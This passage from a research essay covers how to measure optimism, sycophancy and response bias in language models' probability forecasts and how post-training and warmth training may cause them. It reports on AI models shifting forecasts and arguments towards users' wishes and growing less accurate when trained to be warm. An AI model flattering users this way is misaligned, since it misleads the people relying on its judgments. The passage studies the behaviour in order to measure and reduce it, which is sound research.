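| Chance of failure | (100 − p) − θ − s + b = 50 | (100 − p) − θ + s + b = 60 |

A researcher sees only the four answers and works backwards. Tilt and sycophancy both cancel out of the overall average, which leaves the response bias:

b = (56 + 46 + 50 + 60) / 4 − 50 = 3

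To find sycophancy, the researcher adds the two answers about the outcome that the user wants, subtracts the other two and divides by four:

s = (56 + 60 − 46 − 50) / 4 = 5

Subtracting the answers about failure from the answers about success removes both response bias and sycophancy:

p + θ = 50 + (56 + 46 − 50 − 60) / 4 = 48

A study with only hopeful users would have produced only the first column. Its half-difference of 3 implies a 53% chance of success, so the model would have seemed five points more hopeful than it is. Skew is 6 in both columns. If skew differed between them, the response bias would depend on the user's wish, and the formulas would be too simple for that model.

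The researcher can't separate p from θ using the four answers alone. A model with a tilt of 8 judging a bakery with a 40% chance gives the same answers as a model with no tilt judging a bakery with a 48% chance. Asking the same model more questions about this bakery doesn't help, because p and θ always appear together. The researcher needs either the outcomes of many such plans or a second model.

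Suppose a second model answers 47 and 45 about success and 61 and 63 about failure, in the same order as the table. Its p + θ is 50 + (47 + 45 − 61 − 63) / 4 = 42. Both models were asked about the same bakery, so subtracting 42 from the first model's 48 cancels p and shows that the first model's tilt is 6 points higher. The second model's tilt would be 2 if the bakery's true chance were 40%, or −10 if it were 52%, but the gap is 6 in either case.

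These formulas assume that the model shifts its answer equally far towards each user's wish, but the results of Phan and colleagues suggest that many models don't. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of success when no wish is mentioned, 52% to a user who wants success and 36% to one who wants failure. The average for the two users is 44%, six points below the answer without a wish. The 44% figure is the better measure of the model's own expectation if it normally assumes that users want success, but 50% is better if it just adjusts more for users who want failure.

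Adding a user who says they have no stake in the outcome would help decide between these explanations. An answer near 44% would suggest that the model had been answering as if the user were hopeful, while an answer near 50% would suggest that it had not. If stating a wish changes the figure, researchers should report both figures, since most users are likely to get the one without a stated wish.

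The user's stake should also carry no information about the outcome. Someone who bets against a bakery may have seen its accounts, so a model would be right to lower its estimate of the bakery's chances a little. A sweepstake avoids this problem by assigning stakes at random. One user says they drew "still open in three years", and the other says they drew "closed". Each has a reason to want their outcome, but their stake isn't evidence about the bakery.

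### Encouragement and practical help

Helpfulness can make a model's writing look optimistic even when no one has asked for praise. If a user asks a model to assess a plan for a bakery, the model has reason to discuss whether the bakery will fail. A good reply to a user who wants help carrying out the same plan covers ovens, permits and suppliers, and may barely mention failure because the user didn't ask for an assessment.

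Researchers can test whether the request also changes the forecast by asking for the bakery's chance of still trading in three years at the end of both conversations. Suppose the model's estimate is 45% after assessing the plan and 57% after helping with it. Some or all of the 12-point increase may be justified, because the model's help may have improved the plan. To measure how much the improvements explain, researchers can have the model assess the improved plan in a new conversation. If its estimate there is 53%, the improvements account for 8 points, and the other 4 come from having helped with the plan.

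*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) shows why encouragement, like tone, has to be scored separately from the forecast. GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote people's comments on whether someone was in the wrong, making the comments more receptive. The rewrites kept the same verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored as substantially more sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a rating scale tested in four studies, separates excitement from obsequiousness, and its raters tended to see excitement, but not obsequiousness, as a good quality.

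A model's choice of arguments is a more informative feature of free text. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured sycophancy as the share of considerations that supported the participant's initial leaning, in conversations with GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o about 30 tasks. If most participants lean towards going ahead, a high share could reflect optimism rather than sycophancy. Testing the same plan with users who have opposite wishes separates the two here too. Suppose a model gives eight arguments for the bakery and four against to someone who wants to open it, and five for and seven against to someone who would rather not. The shares in favour are 67% and 42%. Their average, 54%, describes the model's view of the plan, and each user's leaning moves the share about 12.5 points from that average.

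### Caution and the status quo

A model can expect a plan to succeed and still advise against it. Suppose the bakery would earn its owner $30,000 if it survived and cost $90,000 if it closed. Going ahead pays on average only if the chance of success is above

loss / (gain + loss) = 90,000 / 120,000 = 75%

A model that gives the bakery a 60% chance of surviving expects it to survive, but it should advise an owner who cares only about the average result not to open it, because the possible loss is too large.

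A researcher can measure caution by telling the model the odds instead of asking for them. The researcher says that the bakery has a 60% chance of succeeding, then 65%, and so on, and records when the advice changes. A model that recommends opening only at 85% or above is ten points more cautious than the average payoff requires. Because the model doesn't estimate the odds, its expectations can't affect the result.

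Models also seem to favor the status quo. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, published in *Environmental Research Communications*. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), chatbots recommended continuing 70% of existing plans but adopting only 34% of new ones.

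ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) tested six chatbots on 24 policy dilemmas, varying the size of the trade-off in each from 1% to 100%. Every version appeared once as a new policy and once as an existing one, and the chatbots gave 28,800 responses. In one dilemma, wind turbines would pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. One chatbot advised against introducing the pause but advised keeping it when it was already policy.

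Both versions stated the same trade-off, so different information about the policy's costs can't explain the 36-point gap. The chatbots might still have expected a new policy to run into more trouble than an established one, and the researchers would have had to ask for forecasts to rule this out. Either way, the same model can look pessimistic about new plans and optimistic about old ones. A test based on recommendations would be especially misleading if it covered only new ventures, as many questions about business plans do.

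This habit may distort comparisons between models less, because the models seem largely to share it. Which chatbot was answering explained only 6.2% of the variation. The habit also depends on the subject, since advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear sign of it. In a related result, PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that models given moral dilemmas endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

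*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* presented two options and switched which one was the status quo. This is a fairer control than calling one bakery "established" and another "new", because a bakery that has survived for five years probably does have better prospects. In one version, a bakery on Station Road is considering a move to Mill Lane, and in the other it is on Mill Lane and considering Station Road. Averaging over both versions removes any preference for a street. If the model recommends staying both times but gives the two locations the same chance of success in both versions, its advice reflects caution about change rather than a gloomy forecast.

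### The complete test

A full test of stable optimism would combine these controls with the ones for wording, language and persona:

1. **Set the rules before collecting answers.** Decide which outcomes count as good, which models to compare and how large a difference would matter, for example three points.
2. **Write the plans.** Use at least 60, described in neutral language, with equal numbers of likely and unlikely successes. Phrase the good outcome with a "not" in half of them. Include plans whose outcomes will become known after the models' release.
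3. **Ask for both outcomes.** Request the chance of success and the chance of failure in separate conversations, and keep answers of exactly 50.
4. **Vary the user's wish.** Ask each question for a user who wants success, a user who wants failure and a user who mentions no wish. Assign the stakes at random, as in a sweepstake.
5. **Vary the setting.** Repeat the questions with no persona and with several personas that imply no outlook. Rotate wordings and languages across the plans in the same way for every model. With five persona conditions, 60 plans require 60 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 1,800 answers per model.
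6. **Separate the parts.** Calculate response bias, sycophancy and p + θ for each model under each persona, and check whether Skew is the same for users with opposite wishes.
7. **Compare the models.** Subtract one model's p + θ from another's on the same plans. Use the generalizability coefficient to see whether the ranking would hold with other personas and plans.
8. **Compare the forecasts with the outcomes.** Once enough results are known, calculate whether each model was too hopeful or too gloomy overall.
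9. **Collect written assessments and advice separately.** Compare "assess this plan" with "help me carry it out", score encouragement apart from the forecast, and switch which option is the status quo. None of these scores should go into the estimate of tilt.
10. **Repeat the test with new plans and new personas.** Use the same models and calculations, and predict the order of the models in advance.

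If the difference in tilt between two models disappears or keeps changing direction under these variations, that would be evidence against a stable trait. Suppose model A is six points more hopeful than model B when users want success and six points less hopeful when they want failure. The average gap is zero, so A is more sycophantic than B but no more optimistic. A gap that reverses between the librarian and the bus driver would also be evidence against a stable trait.

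The estimate also has to be precise enough to count as evidence. An average gap of 0.5 points with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 2 would rule out a three-point difference between the two models. The same gap with an interval from −8 to 9 would not, and the researcher would need more plans or more personas, depending on which caused the spread.

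## Where the tendency comes from in training

If one model stays several points more hopeful than another through all these variations, the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces the base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. Preference training rewards the kinds of answers that people like best. The newest method rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, such as solutions to maths problems.

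Each stage of training could change a model's valence tilt. The example answers it learns from may be encouraging, and the people who rate its answers may prefer good news. Checkable rewards could reduce a tilt if the tasks included forecasts with known outcomes, because overly hopeful forecasts would receive less reward.

### Positive words in the training text

Human writing contains more pleasant words than unpleasant ones. For *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2014), Dodds, Clark and colleagues collected the most common words from 24 bodies of text in ten languages, including books, news, tweets, film subtitles and song lyrics. Native speakers rated each word from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 50 ratings per word. In all 24 collections, the median word scored above the neutral 5, and rare words were about as positive as common ones.

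A model that learns from text with many positive words won't necessarily make hopeful forecasts. The raters saw each word alone, but positive words like "profit" and "friends" can also appear in a sentence about a bad outcome, such as "The bakery never made a profit, and its owner lost money that friends had lent." Dodds and colleagues stress that their result doesn't mean every text leans positive.

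The outcomes people write about probably affect a model's forecasts more than the words they use. Suppose 40 of 100 bakeries survive, and each survivor gets three articles while each closure gets one. Then 120 of the 180 articles, or 67%, are about survivors, and a model that learned the odds by counting articles would overestimate the survival rate by 27 percentage points. If closures got two articles each and survivors one, only 25% of the articles would be about survivors, and the model would underestimate the survival rate by 15 points, even if the wording were just as cheerful.

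Cho and Koshiyama conclude from their cross-language results that models don't inherit the differences in positivity between languages. Spanish had the most positive words in the ratings by Dodds and colleagues and Chinese the least, but the average Skew was similar in the two languages, at +8.0 and +7.4. The conclusion may be right, but these scores can't support it, because valence tilt cancels out of Skew.

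### How models rate gains and losses

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). People rate gains and losses about equally strongly in the same task. Eight of the nine post-trained models rated gains more strongly than equal losses when they saw one amount at a time. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom.

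The same pattern appeared in a base model, Llama 3.1 405B. Its fitted ratings were +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5. Marks and Vollberg therefore doubt that post-training is the only cause, and suggest that models may pick up the imbalance from the positive language people use. They call this evidence preliminary. It comes from one older set of answers, collected with prompts that had formatting errors and didn't state the odds. The provider withdrew the model before they could test it again.

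A response bias towards high numbers could also explain the imbalance. If v is the strength of the feeling and b is the response bias, a win gets v + b and a loss gets −v + b. Ratings of +41 and −32 fit a strength of 36.5 for both and a response bias of 4.5. Researchers could check this by reversing the scale, so that +50 means very unhappy. A model with this bias would then give losses more extreme ratings than wins.

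The imbalance also depended on how Marks and Vollberg posed the questions. When they tested two models with all the amounts in one prompt, the imbalance disappeared in GPT-5-nano and reversed in Kimi K2.5. It was also largely absent when models chose between a gamble and a sure amount.

Even a real imbalance would not be optimism, because the ratings measure how good an outcome would feel, not how likely it is.

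### Eleven models before and after post-training

OptimismBench provides the most direct evidence on post-training. Cho and Koshiyama tested eleven base models and the chat versions their developers made from them, using the same 60 scenarios and ten runs per question. The last column of the table shows how many of the base model's answers the study's software could read. Small mismatches in the changes come from rounding.

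| Model | Skew, base | Skew, chat | Change | Readable base answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 | at least 91% |
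| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 | 58–63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 | 58–63% |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 | at least 99% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 | 11% |

Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training sets the direction of the bias, and that the direction depends on the model family. The changes are large, but the sign of Skew changed in only six of the eleven pairs. In two Qwen pairs, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, Skew ended further from zero than it began, although Cho and Koshiyama write that Qwen's post-training "compresses" the bias in all five.

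The eleven pairs are good evidence that these model families differ, but they are closer to four independent observations than to eleven. Cho and Koshiyama treat the pairs as independent when they give the probability of five falls out of five as 1 in 32, and of four rises out of four as 1 in 16. But four of the five Qwen pairs are different sizes of Qwen3, and models in one family usually share much of their training data and post-training method. If a single method determined the direction for all five Qwen models, the probability that all five would fall is 1 in 2.

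The unreadable answers are a serious problem for Mistral. Only about 127 of its 1,200 answers (sixty scenarios, two questions each, ten runs) were readable, or roughly one per question. Cho and Koshiyama treat the Mistral and Gemma pairs as pilots. They attribute the missing Llama answers to formatting errors unrelated to whether the question was about success or failure. If so, the gaps make the Llama figures noisier but shouldn't bias them in either direction.

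### Optimism or a change in favourite numbers

Skew is twice the response bias, so these changes may only show that post-training made models give higher or lower numbers. A Skew of +36.0 means that the Gemma chat model's two answers add up to 136 on average. The base version's answers add up to 82.5, and the Llama-3.2-1B base model's answers add up to 66.3.

Very small models might produce such totals with answers that depend little on the scenario. A model that answered every question with 33 would have a Skew of −34, close to that of the smallest Llama base model. One that always answered 68 would have a Skew of +36, like the Gemma chat model. Post-training could then greatly change a model's Skew just by changing the number it tends to write.

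The hypothetical example below shows that a change in Skew tells us little about optimism. In each case, post-training lowers Skew from +16 to zero, much as it does in Qwen3-14B.

| Version | Success | Failure | Skew | Half-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58 | 58 | +16 | 0 |
| Chat model, both answers lower | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat model, only success lower | 42 | 58 | 0 | −8 |
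| Chat model, only failure lower | 58 | 42 | 0 | +8 |

Of the three chat models, one is as optimistic as the base model, one is less optimistic and one is more optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama's paper doesn't give separate averages for success and failure in the eleven pairs, but they say they have released all the responses, so anyone with those could calculate the half-difference before and after post-training. Because both versions judged the same scenarios, the change in half-difference is the change in tilt. The calculation should use only scenarios for which both versions gave readable answers to both questions. Otherwise the base model's average could come from an easier set of plans.

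Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the families differ because of what their developers rewarded. In their account, Qwen's developers rewarded truthfulness and robustness, Llama 3's rewarded helpfulness, and Gemma 2 learned by imitating a larger conversational model. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test. With so few families, almost any difference in training methods would fit the pattern just as well.

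### Rewards for confident answers

Preference training could turn a slight human preference for good news into a large tilt. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. If it gives answers A and B the rewards R_A and R_B, then

chance that raters prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

Suppose raters choose the more hopeful of two otherwise equal assessments 55% of the time. The formula gives the hopeful one a reward 0.2 higher. Developers then train the language model to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Fully optimised training multiplies the odds of the hopeful assessment by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a common value, the odds grow by a factor of 7.4. A model that wrote the two assessments equally often before training would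 now write the hopeful one 88% of the time, though real training may stop well short of this.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when raters had rejected the answer. Language models also stated higher confidence after preference training than before.

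Leng and colleagues then changed the reward model so that it preferred high confidence only for good answers. In one test, with a Llama model on maths problems, this reduced the calibration error by 6.44 points compared with ordinary preference training. Because the model's confidence changed when they changed the reward, this is stronger evidence of a cause than a comparison between model families.

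The same design would work for optimism. A researcher could make four copies of an assessment of a bakery, ending two with a 70% or 30% chance of surviving and two with a 70% or 30% chance of closing. A reward model that favours good news would give higher scores to the copies with a 70% chance of surviving and a 30% chance of closing, while one that favours high numbers would give higher scores to both 70% copies. The assessment should support both figures equally well, or the reward model might just be rewarding the better forecast.

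Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, the markers that distinguish the user's text from the model's. They tested six models on multiple-choice questions as base models, as post-trained models without the chat format, and as post-trained models with it. Post-training raised the average calibration error by 13.1 points, and the chat format added another 2.7.

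They also found that models were more confident in an answer when the chat format presented it as their own than when the same answer came from the user. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on the measure of confidence. GPT-5.2 showed the same effect. Sycophancy would instead make models more confident in the user's answers.

The models' confidence in the four answers to a question should add up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and to 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. This is Skew with four outcomes instead of two. If response bias adds b points to each answer, the total is 100 + 4b, so b is about 25 to 54 points in the first case and 9 to 36 in the second. The excess can't be optimism, because none of the answers is good or bad news.

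This could still affect forecasts. A model that has just written that a bakery will survive may give the bakery a better chance than if the user had written the same sentence. But the model would presumably also become more confident after writing that the bakery will close, so the effect would exaggerate any lean in its first answer, not create one. OptimismBench largely avoids this by asking for the number before the reasoning.

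Overconfidence also doesn't seem to explain why Qwen and Llama moved in opposite directions on OptimismBench. The table shows how much calibration error and Skew changed between the base and chat versions of the three models that appear in both studies.

| Model | Change in calibration error | Change in Skew |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +19.9 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +10.0 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +5.2 | +15.2 |

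In their hypothesis, Cho and Koshiyama cite findings that rewarding helpfulness leads to overconfidence. Calibration worsened in all three models, most of all in Qwen3-4B. If overconfidence caused the rise in Skew, Qwen3-4B should have had the largest rise, but its Skew fell.

### Training a model to be warm

Developers also train models to have a particular manner, and this can change more than their tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations with chatbots and had the replies rewritten with more empathy and encouragement, while aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the new replies. The training set was small, with 1,617 conversations according to an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes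 them less reliable* (2025).

The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness without stating one.

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes. Most of the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, which suggests they had not simply become less capable.

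These results make it plausible that warmth would also raise forecasts, but the tests used questions with known answers, not questions about how plans would turn out. If a warm model did give a bakery better odds of success, the reason could be sycophancy. To check, researchers would have to give the original, warm and cold versions of the model the same pairs of questions, with the users in each pair hoping for opposite outcomes.

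Training a model to have a different personality doesn't always change the substance of its answers. Lambert describes versions of Llama 3.1 8B that researchers trained to be sarcastic, caring or poetic, among other personalities. When a user asked where to buy steroids, each version refused in its own style. This is only one question, and a model's refusals may be more stable than the probabilities it gives.

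Companies call this kind of work character training. Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3 to develop traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. In the process Lambert describes, the model writes questions relevant to a trait, answers them, ranks its answers by how well they fit the trait, and is then trained further using the ranking. A company could train for "hopeful" this way, or produce hopefulness by accident while training for "encouraging". Lambert notes that little public research had explored character training as of mid-2026, so outsiders can't easily tell which traits a company's training has strengthened.

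Researchers can look for such side effects using persona vectors. They average a model's internal activity while it shows a trait, then subtract the average while it suppresses the trait. The resulting vector is a direction in that activity that corresponds to the trait. Adding the vector while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also measure how far each training example lies along this direction to find the examples most likely to change the model.

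A vector for optimism will mostly capture tone if the hopeful examples are cheerful and the gloomy ones sad. The two sets should share the same neutral wording and differ only in the chance they give the good outcome. Half the examples in each set should state the chance of success and half the chance of failure, so that the vector doesn't just capture high numbers.

### An experiment to find the source

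Finding the source of a tilt requires a model whose training is fully public. One candidate is OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. A researcher could give the same balanced test to copies from several points in pretraining and to copies saved after each stage of post-training.

The prompt has to stay the same throughout, including for base models that haven't been trained to chat. A few worked examples at the start would show the model how to answer. They should include equal numbers of high and low probabilities, because a base model may copy the numbers in them. The researcher can then test the final model both with and without the chat format, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did. Some questions should also state the odds, so that the researcher can exclude any copy that can't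 repeat a stated 25% from the rest of the test.

The results might look like this invented example:

| Saved copy | Success | Failure | Skew | Half-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 52 | 54 | +6 | −1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57 | 53 | +10 | +2 |
| After preference training | 63 | 49 | +12 | +7 |
| After training on checkable answers | 62 | 50 | +12 | +6 |

Preference training adds the most tilt here (5 points), although Skew rises by only 2. Supervised fine-tuning adds 3 points, and the last stage removes 1.

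That would identify the stage but not the cause, since preference training involves a set of answers, raters' choices and a training method. The researcher can then return to the copy saved just before that stage and repeat the stage with one ingredient changed. If the researcher suspects that raters favour good news, the new version could use pairs of answers in which the more hopeful one is preferred exactly half the time. The old and new sets should match in size, topics, length and accuracy. If the tilt then rises by 1 point instead of 5, the preference for hopeful answers accounts for about 4 points of the original rise.

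Training also involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so each version needs several runs. If the tilt varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, five runs of each version would measure the difference to within about 2 points. With only one run of each, a 3-point difference could easily arise by chance.

Continuing pretraining from a late checkpoint would take far less compute than repeating all of pretraining. One copy would train on business stories in which bakeries survive as often as they do in reality, and another on stories in which most of them thrive. Both copies would then go through the same post-training. If they differ in optimism by 6 points before post-training and 1 point after it, post-training mostly erases what the model learned from the stories. If the difference stays at 6 points, changing the pretraining text could correct the optimistic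 tilt.
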